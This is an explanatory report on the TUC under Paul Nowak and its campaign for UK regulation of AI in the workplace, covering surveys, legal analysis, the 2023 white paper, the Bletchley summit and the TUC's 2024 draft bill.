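# Paul Nowak and the TUC on workers' rights and AI regulation in the UK

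## Paul Nowak and the TUC's work on AI before 2023

Paul Nowak is a British trade unionist and, since 29 December 2022, the general secretary of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 47 unions with about 5.3 million members. Under him the TUC has campaigned for a law on artificial intelligence (AI) at work. It argues that British employers already use software to hire, rate, schedule and dismiss people, and that those people have little say in this and few ways to contest the result. Between 2020 and 2022, under his predecessor Frances O'Grady, the TUC had already surveyed workers, commissioned a legal analysis, written a manifesto and polled workers on surveillance. Much of what Nowak has since asked of ministers first appeared in that work.

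### How the TUC makes policy

The TUC was founded in 1868 and represents most unionised workers in England and Wales; Scotland has its own congress. The TUC has no formal tie to the Labour Party, although several of its largest unions do.

The TUC's policy comes from Congress, its annual conference in September. Under the rules of the TUC (2022), a union sends one delegate for every 5,000 members and may normally submit two motions of up to 250 words. In a card vote it has one vote per 1,000 members, so the big unions hold most of the votes. Between Congresses, responsibility passes to the General Council, whose 56 members, according to the TUC, meet every two months to oversee the work programme and approve new policy initiatives. The rules also require the Council to watch all legislation affecting labour and to initiate legislation when Congress directs it to, so drafting a bill is an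 ordinary part of the TUC's work.

Congress elects the general secretary, who sits on the General Council and keeps the post for as long as the Council and the delegates are satisfied, up to the age of 65. He can act alone to look into a dispute between two unions, summon them before a disputes committee, or offer advice when a strike threatens to draw in other unions' members. As the TUC's public voice, he also has considerable freedom over emphasis and timing. But the rules don't allow him to make policy by himself or call a strike. Nowak told the 2023 Congress that his job was to lead the TUC and that only the unions could recruit members. The same division of roles applies to work on AI. The TUC's *Congress 2026 General Council Report* (2026) records that it helped with scripts and activist training when the performers' union Equity held its own indicative ballot on AI protections. The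 ballot produced a 99 per cent yes vote on a 75 per cent turnout.

### Nowak's route to the job

Nowak was born on Merseyside in 1972. At 17 he took a job at an Asda supermarket in Bromborough and joined the union because someone handed him a form on his first day. Five years later, when he was an activist in a call centre, an agency sacked him, by his own account for helping to organise a union. Until he became a union official he had worked only on temporary and agency contracts, according to *Paul Nowak*, a profile by the think tank IPPR. O'Grady then gave him a place on the TUC's organising academy, and he joined the TUC's staff in 2000. He became its regional secretary in the North East, then assistant general secretary in 2013 and deputy general secretary in 2016. Many accounts date his leadership from January 2023, but he took over a few days earlier. In September 2026 the Chancellor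 and the Bank of England announced his appointment to the Bank's Court of Directors, its governing board, for a term to August 2030.

Nowak's biography has some bearing on how he talks about technology. In the 2023 speech he named AI among the challenges that call for stronger unions, and warned that without them AI would deliver a "digital dividend" to the technology giants and not to workers. The TUC uses the phrase to mean the productivity gains from AI, which it wants workers to share. His argument is mainly about bargaining power. His early jobs are also relevant because young agency workers with short service are the kind of people British dismissal law protects least.

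### Management by software

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do or support a manager's work, such as allocating shifts, scoring performance or recommending discipline. The TUC took the term from the legal scholar Jeremias Prassl, who had applied it in 2018 to the gig economy, where an app matches workers to jobs and rates them afterwards. By 2020 the TUC thought the practice had spread well beyond the gig economy.

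One of its examples came from a representative of the Communication Workers Union. In a call centre, an AI system decided which customer reached which member of staff. Some staff got more callers who wanted to cancel and others more who wanted to upgrade, yet management gave everyone the same targets for keeping customers and selling extras. The workers tried to find out how the algorithm worked but failed, so they could not check whether it allocated calls fairly. The representative blamed these difficulties for significant levels of mental health absence. The labour lawyer Joe Atkinson, in a review with the same title as the TUC report, *Technology managing people*, wrote that the use of AI to manage workers was often overlooked because most of the debate had been about automation and the number of jobs.

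The TUC's interest had begun with surveillance. O'Grady was already asking for a change in the law in August 2018 (ITV News, *Workers fear increased monitoring by employers according to new TUC research*, 2018). HRreview reported that 79 per cent of workers in that research wanted employers to have a legal duty to consult and reach agreement before using surveillance. The pandemic and the move to home working made the subject more pressing, and in 2020 the TUC set up a working group of about 20 union representatives and legal experts.

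The group's first product was the TUC's *Technology managing people*, published in November 2020. It draws partly on online questionnaires that unions circulated from July to September 2020, which 940 workers and 118 union representatives answered. Most of these workers were union members and a disproportionate number worked in education, and the TUC warned that the results were not representative. The report also uses a poll of 2,133 workers in England and Wales by the firm BritainThinks, which the TUC said was weighted to match the working population.

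In the questionnaire, 22 per cent of respondents had experience of technology making or informing decisions about absence, 15 per cent about ratings, and 14 per cent each about allocating work and timetabling shifts. Only 6 per cent said anyone had asked for their consent to the use of such tools, and 5 per cent would trust the tools to make decisions about people at work. When asked whether their employer might be using these technologies without their knowledge, 89 per cent answered "yes" or "not sure".

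These figures are a poor guide to how common AI was. People who care about a subject are more likely to fill in questionnaires about it, and 17 per cent of the self-selected group reported automated screening of their CVs, against 7 per cent in the representative poll. "Technology making or informing decisions" could also describe a simple rota program. The TUC took the 89 per cent as a sign that AI was far more widespread than its survey showed. The answer does show that workers did not know how widely AI was used, which is a reason for transparency whatever the true extent.

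The BritainThinks results carry more weight and are less one-sided. Only 28 per cent of workers felt comfortable with technology making decisions about people at work, and 56 per cent agreed that new monitoring technology damages trust. A third of those on insecure contracts felt that their employer monitored all their activity. But 54 per cent were comfortable with the current level of monitoring, and 37 per cent thought it gave a fair record of what happens at work. The TUC relied most on the finding that 75 per cent wanted employers to be legally required to consult and agree with workers before bringing in new monitoring. It used all this evidence to draw up a list of objectives, headed by earlier consultation and collective bargaining over technology and data (negotiation between employer and union on behalf of the whole workforce). It also wanted workers to have more information about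 these systems and more control over their own data.

### What the law already covered

The TUC asked Robin Allen QC and Dee Masters what a worker could do about a bad automated decision. Both are barristers at Cloisters chambers who work together as the AI Law Consultancy, and they later drafted the TUC's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (2024). In *Technology Managing People*, Allen and Masters (2021) built four case studies from academic research, public sources and the TUC's testimony. For each, they examined which laws applied and whether a worker could use them in practice. They reached 15 conclusions and made 17 recommendations. Although they were writing for a campaigning client, they found that existing law was by no means useless against AI and that its gaps were specific.

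Data protection law was the closest thing the UK had to a law on AI at work. The UK GDPR, Britain's version of the European data protection regulation, and the Data Protection Act 2018 allow an employer to process personal data only on certain grounds. Article 22 of the UK GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, those made with no meaningful human involvement, and Article 21 lets people object to some kinds of processing. The weakness was in Article 6, which lists the permitted grounds. Employers can seldom rely on consent, because few employees are free to refuse. That leaves processing that is "necessary" for the employment contract, or for the employer's legitimate interests where the worker's rights do not override them.

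Allen and Masters tested these grounds on an employer whose software logs hours, keystrokes and social media use and photographs staff every ten minutes. Logging hours may well be necessary to the contract. The photographs seem much less likely to be, but there was hardly any case law to settle the point and no binding guidance for employers. On the barristers' reading, the right to object and the protection against solely automated decisions apply when an employer relies on its legitimate interests, but not when it relies on the contract. An employer that could use either ground would therefore have reason to prefer the contract. The barristers also found no general right to a personal explanation of a decision.

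The Equality Act 2010 was better suited to dealing with AI. It prohibits indirect discrimination, where a "provision, criterion or practice" puts people who share a characteristic such as sex or race at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. Allen and Masters argued that an algorithm, or the data behind it, could count as such a practice, though no court had yet confirmed this. In their example, a social media platform's software shows a neutrally worded advertisement for a science and engineering job to men 20 per cent more often than to women. They thought a woman who would have applied has a good claim, since the employer could have advertised on a specialist site open to everyone. But she will probably never know she has a claim, because she did not see the advertisement. Anyone who suspects bias must also work out whether it came from the employer, the software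 company or the training data.

Unfair dismissal law under the Employment Rights Act 1996 gave stronger protection still, but only to those it covered. The case study concerns a long-standing employee on a final warning for absence. She falls ill and sends in a doctor's note, which the automated absence system fails to process correctly. The system summons her to a dismissal hearing, and the manager relies on its record and dismisses her. (A respondent to the TUC's survey had described a similar sickness review that ignored doctors' notes, though without the dismissal.) With two years' service she would probably win at an employment tribunal, because the employer relied on a false fact and the software's error would not excuse that. She would generally have no such claim if she had less service, or if she were legally a "worker", a category with fewer rights than an employee that includes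 many agency and gig workers. She could still rely on the UK GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate, but not in an employment tribunal, which is cheaper and easier to use than the ordinary courts.

The law on collective bargaining also left a gap. Employers that recognised a union had to disclose information the union needed for bargaining, but no law obliged employers to bargain over AI, and the duty to disclose did not apply to those that recognised no union.

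### The manifesto and the surveillance poll

The TUC published the legal analysis in March 2021 together with a short manifesto, the TUC's *Dignity at work and the AI revolution* (2021). The manifesto contains no new evidence. It sets out values for employers to adopt and then turns the barristers' recommendations into demands, most of them aimed at the gaps just described:

- For data protection, statutory guidance on Articles 6, 21 and 22, a right to a personal explanation, and a right to human review of every high-risk decision, whether or not a machine made it alone.
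- For equality law, a reversed burden of proof when a worker challenges a high-risk system, and liability for everyone in the chain from developer to employer, subject to a defence of having taken reasonable steps.
- For dismissal, a right, enforceable in the employment tribunal, not to suffer for decisions based on inaccurate data.
- For the collective gap, a statutory duty to consult trade unions before employers deploy high-risk systems.

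The TUC also proposed a right to disconnect from work outside working hours and a right to "data reciprocity", which would let workers collect and combine data about their own workplace. A union could, for instance, analyse this data to support a claim for better conditions. In LabourList's *AI must be used to benefit workers* (2021), written on the day of publication, the TUC called some of its proposals non-negotiable, including the rule that employers should use AI for important decisions about people only if those decisions are easy to explain.

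Nearly everything in the manifesto depends on the term "high-risk", which the TUC wanted to define "as broadly as possible without inhibiting harmless uses", leaving the detail to guidance for each sector. This is more an aim than a definition, and an employer could not tell from it whether a rota program counts. The proposed duty to consult also differs from what the public had endorsed. In the 2020 poll, 75 per cent wanted employers to consult workers about monitoring and reach agreement with them, whereas the manifesto proposed that employers consult unions about AI. This duty is weaker because consultation leaves the decision with the employer, but wider because it covers uses of AI other than monitoring. The manifesto also leaves open who would represent staff where there is no union.

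Early in 2022 the TUC published a new BritainThinks poll on workplace surveillance, carried out in December 2021 among 2,209 workers in England and Wales using the same sampling criteria as before. Sixty per cent believed that their current or most recent employer had monitored them in some way, up from 53 per cent in 2020. Reports of monitored devices rose from 20 to 24 per cent and of monitored phone calls from 11 to 14 per cent. Workers in financial services were the most likely to report some form of monitoring (74 per cent), followed by those in utilities and in retail and wholesale (both 73 per cent). With samples of this size, a seven-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the poll measured what workers noticed or suspected, and its definition of surveillance included CCTV and recorded calls, much of which involves no AI.

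Opinion had moved further, with 82 per cent supporting a legal duty to consult before monitoring. Some 72 per cent, up from 61, thought that using technology to make decisions about workers could increase unfair treatment unless it was carefully regulated. The TUC tied the results to the Post Office scandal, in which hundreds of people were wrongly prosecuted for theft and false accounting after a software error. That software was an accounting system, not AI, but the comparison is fair up to a point, because the Post Office trusted its computer records over the people it accused.

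O'Grady used the poll to repeat the demands for consultation and human review, and to press ministers for a long-promised employment bill that would include the right to disconnect. The government, by contrast, had recently consulted on loosening the GDPR, the law that workers subject to automated decisions relied on most, while the European Union was preparing legislation specifically on AI. When Nowak took over at the end of 2022, Britain had neither the employment bill nor an AI law.

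## The 2023 white paper and the Bletchley Park summit

On 29 March 2023, when Nowak had led the TUC for three months, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a policy document on which ministers consult before acting). It proposed that existing regulators apply five principles, each in its own field: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress (a way to challenge a decision and have it put right). It did not propose an AI law or an AI regulator.

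The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to pass a law later, when Parliament had time, requiring regulators, but not employers, to have "due regard" to them. They said they would drop this plan if the voluntary system worked without it.

### The case for waiting, and the TUC's reply

Michelle Donelan, then the science and technology secretary, argued that early legislation could place undue burdens on business and slow the adoption of AI, which the government was counting on for growth. She also argued that rigid rules would make it harder to respond to a fast-changing technology. Regulators, in her view, knew their own sectors and could fit the principles to each use, which matters because the same chatbot can summarise an article or give medical advice. She was hopeful that AI would take over form-filling at work and leave teachers more time to teach.

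Nowak responded the same day. In *TUC criticises “flimsy” and “vague” Artificial Intelligence (AI) white paper*, he accused the government of "passing the buck", complained that regulators would get no clear guidance, and dismissed the plan as a series of "flimsy commitments". The Morning Star's *Unions criticise government's ‘flimsy’ and ‘vague’ artificial Intelligence white paper* reported this as an objection to using existing regulators instead of a new one. But his statement doesn't ask for a new regulator, and the TUC's *Consultation response to AI White Paper* (2023), sent in June, accepted that it was logical for regulators to apply the principles.

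That response is milder and more precise than Nowak's statement. The TUC called the context-specific approach sensible and a statutory duty on regulators a step in the right direction. Asked whether the framework struck the right balance between innovation and risk, it replied "To a degree". Its main objection was that the white paper made no specific provision for the workplace. Two regulators had an obvious interest in workplace AI, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for data protection and the Equality and Human Rights Commission for discrimination, and a dispute over an algorithm could easily involve both. The TUC doubted that either had the money or expertise. It noted that the ICO had decided 84 matters in the previous year, while employment tribunals in England and Wales had produced 11,155 judgments. The comparison is crude, because tribunals hear every sort of employment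 claim, but it helps to explain why the TUC wanted rights that workers could enforce in tribunals.

The government's argument about flexibility is strongest against rules written for a particular technology, and the TUC proposed few of those. A right to human review of a dismissal, or a duty to consult before software starts scoring staff, governs what the employer does, so it would still apply if the software changed. The white paper also favoured regulating the use of AI rather than the technology, so the two sides were closer on this point than they sounded. They disagreed mainly over the burden new rights would place on employers, which was hard to judge because the TUC defined "high-risk" loosely.

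The TUC also warned that Britain risked becoming an international outlier. It cited the American Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, Canada's mandatory algorithmic impact assessments and the European Union's AI Act, which was then nearing adoption. Only the AI Act would bind private employers, since the Blueprint was not law and the Canadian assessments applied to the federal government's own systems.

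### The data protection bill

Three weeks before the white paper, the government had introduced the second version of its Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which was meant to simplify data law and encourage innovation. The TUC saw the bill and the white paper as a single problem because, without an AI law, workers would depend even more on the UK GDPR, which the bill would weaken.

The bill would have allowed solely automated decisions with serious effects as long as the employer observed certain safeguards, whereas Article 22 bans them unless an exception applies. It would also have cut back the data protection impact assessment, which organisations must carry out before high-risk processing, and removed the duty to seek the views of the people affected or their representatives. That duty applied only "where appropriate", so it was not a firm right to consultation, but unions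 had begun to advise their members on how to use it. To show what the existing rules could do, the TUC cited a "robo-firing" case in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, in which drivers had successfully relied on the GDPR's rights of access and its limits on automated decisions.

Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, told a TUC conference on AI in London in April that ministers were refusing to regulate AI properly while "watering down important protections". The bill fell in May 2024, when Sunak called an early election and Parliament ran out of time to pass it.

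### Whitley's motion and the 2024 response

Mick Whitley, the Labour MP for Birkenhead, tried to turn the TUC's manifesto into legislation. On 17 May 2023 he proposed a bill on AI and workers' rights under the ten-minute rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new bill. His speech, in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers' Rights)* (2023), follows the manifesto closely, including on the rights to human review and to disconnect.

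Whitley went further on consultation than the manifesto he drew on. The manifesto called for employers to consult unions about high-risk systems, whereas he described a duty to consult employees and their unions before introducing AI into the workplace. That duty would have given staff without a union a say. Read literally, it would also have covered low-risk tools such as spam filters.

The Commons let Whitley bring in the bill without a vote, which at that stage commits MPs to very little. He said he was realistic about its chances and hoped at least to start a conversation. MPs were due to debate it on 24 November, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in October, Computer Weekly reported. The TUC (2024) later named it as one of the inspirations for its own draft bill.

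The government responded to the white paper consultation on 6 February 2024 and kept to its plan. In the foreword to the response, it defended an "agile, sector-based approach" that let regulators design measures for different parts of the economy. It accepted that legislation would "ultimately" be necessary once the risks were better understood, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted. But the new responsibilities it went on to examine were for developers of highly capable general-purpose systems, not for employers who use AI on their staff. It later issued non-binding guidance for employers on AI in recruitment.

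Nowak replied that day, in the TUC's *Government is still “ducking the issue” of regulating AI at work* (2024). He said a "minimalist approach" would leave many people at risk of exploitation and discrimination, and asked for "employment-specific legislation" to give workers and business certainty. The appeal to business was shrewd, because the government had complained in its white paper that a patchwork of existing rules was creating uncertainty for companies.

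### The summit and the open letter

Between the white paper and the response, Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023), it covered frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and focused on the risks of misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. The government left out bias, misinformation and "mass automation" because it thought existing international bodies and national policies were better placed to deal with them.

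There was a good case for a narrow agenda. The summit lasted only two days, and governments as far apart as those of the United States and China were more likely to agree on a short list of dangers than on a long one. The American think tank CSIS, in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, judged the summit a substantive contribution to global AI governance. But the British government said the white paper would cover the wider risks in Britain, and the white paper had no plan for the workplace.

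On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. The TUC organised it with Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, and Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists the main signatories, including the American union federation AFL-CIO, the European and international union confederations, Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, an American research body. British unions such as Prospect also signed.

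The letter complained that the summit had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI and that civil society's involvement had been "selective and limited". It called the summit a "closed door event" that focused too much on remote "existential risks" from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. It listed "being fired from your job by algorithm" among the present harms and asked for the people most exposed to such harms to have an equal seat at the table.

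Bell, not Nowak, spoke for the TUC when the letter came out, saying that it "shouldn't just be tech bros and politicians" who shaped the future of AI. Nowak made a similar complaint in his February 2024 statement. He said that working people must have a seat at the table. American unions were at the heart of AI policy, he said, while British ones had been "marginalised along with broader civil society". The comparison had some basis at the time. The Institute for the Future of Work's *AI as Co-Pilot?* (2023) observed that work featured heavily in President Biden's executive order on AI, issued just before the summit, but was not on the summit's formal agenda.

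### Who was in the room

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) lists 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 from industry, 27 foreign governments and seven multilateral organisations. None of them is a trade union. The United Nations attended, but the list does not include the International Labour Organization, the UN agency in which unions have seats. The technology companies' trade body, techUK, had a place, but the Confederation of British Industry did not, so employers in general had no representative either.

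Nowak was therefore right about unions, but "marginalised" fits civil society less well. The list included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which both work on present-day harms from AI, as well as Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, two of the letter's signatories. The letter's word "selective" is fair, though. AI Now objected in a joint statement with other groups that only "a small subset" of civil society organisations working on AI had received invitations.

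Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, had warned of "very tough decisions about invitations". UKTN (2023) reported him saying that the only companies invited would be those building the most powerful models, so that others could scrutinise them. The final list nevertheless included techUK, even though it builds no models. The government also pointed to its wider consultation. *AI Safety Summit: summary of pre-Summit engagement* (2023) describes 24 events and records a worry that even safely deployed AI could affect jobs. It names learned societies, techUK and the British Standards Institution among the partners, but no union. One union leader, Naomi Pohl of the Musicians' Union, did speak at an official fringe event that Warwick Business School hosted in London.

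The summit's documents contain little about work. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed by 28 countries and the European Union, mentions employment once, as an area of daily life where AI is already in use and poses significant risks. It gives civil society a part in AI safety but does not mention workers or unions. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023) describes the first day's eight roundtables. None was about work, though one covered AI's effects on society, including crime, elections and inequality.

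### Was frontier risk the wrong subject?

The absence of workers from the summit and the choice of subject are separate complaints, though critics often treat them as one, and the letter encourages this. Sunak could have invited the TUC without changing his agenda, or held a summit on workplace software with only the software companies present.

The guest list confirms the complaint that unions were absent, though their absence mattered more in some sessions than in others. Unions have no special knowledge of biological weapons, but they know what happens when an employer installs a new system. Mary Towers, the TUC policy officer who led its work on AI, told the Royal Academy of Engineering that workers were "the true experts on their roles". That expertise was a good reason to include a union in the roundtable on society, whose conclusions included a call to involve citizens in how AI is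 used.

The letter's complaint about the summit's subject is weaker. Misuse made up half of the remit, and the letter does not discuss it, although the roundtable on misuse concluded that the best models of the day already made some attacks slightly easier. The roundtable on loss of control found that existing models posed no existential risk but that nobody could rule one out from future systems. It was reassured partly because the models of 2023 generally failed at planning towards a goal. Models have since become far better at this, and the letter's description of existential risk as "remote" now looks complacent.

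Work on one kind of risk also did not prevent work on the other. Participants made this point, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), and so did four national academies in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The TUC had a stronger case on the government's priorities. Sunak used the summit to launch an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models, but three months later his government again declined to legislate on AI at work. In a speech on 26 October, he had argued against rushing to regulate because governments first needed to understand the technology. That argument is serious for frontier models, but much weaker for software that had been sifting job applications for years.

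Later summits gave work more attention, though it is harder to establish whether unions themselves gained. The Seoul summit of May 2024 added innovation and inclusion to the theme of safety. France made the future of work one of five themes at the Paris summit in February 2025. The closing statement, which Britain declined to sign, referred to working conditions and "social dialogue", the usual term for talks between employers and unions. The nearest equivalent at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 was a working group on human capital, concerned largely with skills. Paris was a clear advance on Bletchley in its attention to work, but there is less reason to think that unions had a larger place at Seoul or New Delhi.

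## The TUC's 2024 draft bill on AI at work

On 18 April 2024 the TUC responded to the white paper by publishing a complete draft law, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill, which has 52 clauses and four schedules. The bill turns most of the 2021 manifesto into rights that workers could enforce in an employment tribunal. It also adopts the white paper's five principles, adds a sixth on equality, and requires regulators to apply them (clause 41). The law firm Linklaters noted at the time that the bill had no government backing, and it has not become law.

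### How the TUC made the bill

The TUC announced a taskforce on 4 September 2023 to draft the bill and lobby for it. Robin Allen KC and Dee Masters, who had written the 2021 legal analysis, drafted the text with colleagues at Cloisters. A special advisory committee commented on it. Kate Bell chaired the committee with Gina Neff, who ran the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge University. According to the TUC, its members included unions, academics, techUK, the human resources body CIPD, and four MPs: the Conservative David Davis, Labour's Darren Jones and Mick Whitley, and Chris Stephens of the Scottish National Party.

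The committee met three times between September 2023 and February 2024. According to the TUC's *The AI Bill project*, members received the latest draft before each meeting and sent in comments, and the barristers revised it afterwards. The third meeting was on 6 February, the day the government confirmed that it would keep to the white paper. The barristers finished two weeks later, and the TUC's Executive Committee approved the bill for publication on 5 March.

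The committee's membership is good evidence that the drafters listened to industry, but it does not show that industry endorsed the bill. The TUC stated that the policy in the bill was its own and not necessarily that of the organisations on the committee. Before the bill was written, CIPD's head of policy, Ben Willmott, told HR Magazine in *TUC launches AI taskforce to safeguard workers’ rights* that his organisation wanted to inform any future legislation, but he did not commit to supporting it. The TUC's launch release, *UK is “losing race against time” to regulate AI in the workplace*, includes praise from Neff, the Institute for the Future of Work, Connected by Data and a fellow of the British Computer Society, but quotes nobody from techUK or CIPD.

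### Who and what the bill covers

The bill protects employees, the wider legal category of workers, and jobseekers (clause 10). Jobseekers are a new category: equality law already covered people who apply for a job, but the drafters also wanted to cover those who keep a profile online and never learn that an employer's software has passed them over. The bill does not cover people genuinely in business on their own account.

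Most of the bill's duties apply when an employer uses AI for "high-risk" decision-making, a term the manifesto had left vague. Clause 5 covers any decision "taken or supported by" an AI system. This is much wider than Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which an employer can avoid by having a manager make a meaningful final decision. Under clause 6, a decision is high-risk if it could have legal effects on the person or "other similarly significant effects". Schedule 2 lists activities that count as high-risk unless the employer proves otherwise, including recruitment, pay, working hours, discipline, performance assessment and dismissal.

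The explanatory notes give examples of what the bill covers. A supermarket system that forecasts footfall and sets shift times is covered, even if it uses no personal data about staff. A bottle factory's system for deciding how many bottles to make is not covered, provided that it doesn't affect shifts, and neither is filtering data in a spreadsheet. A rota program would therefore be covered if it uses AI to decide when people work.

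### One dismissal under the bill

Suppose a warehouse with 300 staff and a recognised union buys software from an outside supplier. The software scores pickers on speed, using data from handheld scanners, and issues warnings for low scores. After three warnings it recommends dismissal. Leah, a picker, is 58 and has worked there as an employee for eight months. The software recommends dismissing her, and a manager approves.

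Before using the software to score anyone, the employer would have to complete a Workplace AI Risk Assessment describing the system, its logic, the data it uses, how the employer will check its accuracy, and the risks to workers' rights in areas such as equality, privacy and safety (clause 14). The employer would repeat the assessment at least every 12 months, and later versions would also record how often a human had changed the software's decisions and whether the software had harmed anyone. No regulator would have to approve the assessment, and the bill doesn't expressly forbid the employer to go ahead if the risks are serious. Staff and regulators could, however, hold the employer to what it wrote in the assessment.

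At least a month before the scoring began, the employer would have to share the assessment with its workers, listen to their concerns and discuss how to remove or reduce any adverse effects (clause 15). Separately, it would have to consult the union "with a view to reaching agreement", and do so again every year (clause 39). The drafters modelled this duty on collective redundancy law. Where there was no recognised union, the employer would consult elected or appointed employee representatives, which settles a question the manifesto had left open. The union would have no veto, so the employer could still start using the software if the talks failed.

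In April 2024 the same employer would probably have needed a data protection impact assessment, but would have had no firm duty to show it to staff or seek their views. Health and safety law required it to consult safety representatives about the safety consequences of new technology, but not about whether the scoring was fair.

Within three months of the software going into use, the employer must enter it in a register that workers and jobseekers can read (clause 16). That is a long time for a jobseeker who has never seen the risk assessment. After her first warning, Leah could ask for a written explanation of how the decision affected her personally, and the employer would have 28 days to reply (clause 17). She could also ask for a human to reconsider the warning (clause 18), for example if a broken scanner had slowed her down. That person must have suitable training, be able to discuss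 the facts with her, and have the power to change the result.

Both rights have exceptions for vexatious requests and for cases where an explanation is not "reasonably practicable". The second exception makes sense in clause 17, but the drafters repeated it in clause 18. Read literally, an employer could refuse human reconsideration because it cannot explain the software. This looks like a copying error, since the notes describe reconsideration as a safeguard against software that cannot be explained.

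Leah had weaker rights under the law as it stood in April 2024. She could ask for her personal data and have mistakes in it corrected. She could demand human intervention only if the decision was solely automated, and the employer would argue that it wasn't, because the manager had approved her dismissal.

The bill would make the largest difference to the dismissal itself. With eight months' service, Leah could not normally have claimed unfair dismissal in 2024, when the law required two years. Clause 33 would let her claim from her first day if the main reason for her dismissal was "unfair reliance" on high-risk decision-making. The employer would have to prove that its reliance was fair, and the tribunal would examine whether it had carried out the duties in clauses 14 to 18. In a similar example in the notes, an employer dismisses someone after three AI-issued warnings without first answering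 a request for human reconsideration, and the dismissal is automatically unfair. Leah could also apply for interim relief, an order that can keep her pay going until the hearing (clause 36). However, her dismissal could well be fair if the employer had done everything the bill requires and the manager had checked the scores properly.

### Proving discrimination

Suppose Leah also suspects that the software flags older pickers more often. Under the Equality Act, she would have to prove facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination before the employer had to disprove it. Those facts are difficult to prove when the employer holds all the scores. Clause 29 removes this first stage for claims that arise from reliance on AI, so the employer would have to show that neither the software nor the manager had discriminated.

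In return, the bill gives employers a new defence. An employer that cannot disprove discrimination still wins if it did not create or modify the system, audited it for discrimination before use, and had safeguards afterwards, including monitored steps to stop staff using it in a discriminatory way. The notes describe a woman whom an automated system repeatedly assigns to inferior projects. Her employer cannot explain why, but it audited the system and reviews its effects every year, so the drafters conclude that its defence would succeed.

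This is a concession to employers. Under existing law, buying a biased tool from somebody else is not in itself a defence, so some workers might lose claims that they could win now. The drafters argue that employers need an incentive to check what they buy. They leave open claims against others in the supply chain, but Leah would find it harder to bring a claim against a distant software company than against her employer. The defence is also hard to meet, because it requires an audit at every stage of the system's development, including the collection of training data. Few warehouses could manage that without the supplier's help.

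Her union could look for a pattern itself. Clause 38 would entitle a union to the data about its members that an employer uses for AI decisions, going back up to 52 weeks. The employer would have to anonymise the data unless members agreed otherwise in writing, and any member could opt out. The clause would put the manifesto's "data reciprocity" into law, and unions had no equivalent right in 2024. If the data included age bands, the union could compare the scores of older and younger pickers and use the result in negotiations as well as at a tribunal.

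The supplier might also offer a camera that judges from workers' faces whether they are paying attention. Clause 21 would prohibit the employer from using it for high-risk decisions that are detrimental to a worker. The employer could still use it to warn a tired driver, for example, as long as nothing detrimental followed. The clause is therefore narrower than the outright ban that the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Draft law calls for protections at work when employers use AI* (2024) describes. In April 2024, UK law had no specific ban on such cameras, although data protection law restricted how an employer could collect and use the footage.

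Leah's claims depend partly on her being an employee. Someone classed as a "worker" would have the rights to an explanation and to reconsideration, but not the new protection against dismissal. Agency staff might have even fewer rights, because the bill places its duties on the worker's employer, and a warehouse that hires pickers through an agency is often not their employer. The bill has no clause for this, which is odd given how many warehouses rely on agency labour.

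### The bill and the EU AI Act

The European Parliament had approved the EU's AI Act the month before, and the drafters borrowed parts of it, including its provisions on testing new systems under supervision. Both texts use a definition of AI based on one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and both treat hiring, performance monitoring and dismissal as high-risk. They differ mainly in whom they regulate.

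The AI Act covers many uses of AI outside employment and puts its heaviest duties on the companies that develop high-risk systems. Before selling the scoring software, Leah's supplier would have to manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, document how it works and design it so that humans can oversee it. The warehouse would have lighter duties, such as following the supplier's instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the software. The TUC's bill, by contrast, regulates the employer closely and affects the developer mostly through the audit that the employer needs for its defence. A British employer under the bill might therefore have to press its supplier for information that a European supplier would have to prepare anyway.

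The bill gives unions a much larger role than the EU's AI Act does. Article 26 of the Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but not to consult anyone or share data with unions. The Act lets member states pass laws that favour workers more, and some already have strong consultation rights. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions, but it creates no claim for unfair dismissal.

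The Act is stricter on emotion recognition in one respect, because it bans systems that infer emotions at work whether or not they harm anyone, except for medical or safety reasons. The bill is wider, since it also covers attention. Linklaters pointed out that breaking the EU ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, whereas the bill offers compensation set by a tribunal. But a fine goes to the state, so compensation would help Leah more.

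The EU's ban has applied since February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems at work, including the duty to inform workers, were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027. The TUC's bill allowed two years from its passage until it took full effect. If Parliament had passed it promptly in 2024, British employers would have faced the main duties before their European competitors.

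### What workers told YouGov

To support the launch, the TUC commissioned a poll from YouGov, which surveyed 2,324 UK adults online on 4 and 5 April 2024 and put the questions to the 1,451 who were in work. Of these, 69 per cent thought the law should require employers to consult staff before introducing "new technologies such as AI". Seventy-one per cent opposed AI making decisions about performance management and bonuses, 77 per cent about hiring and 86 per cent about firing.

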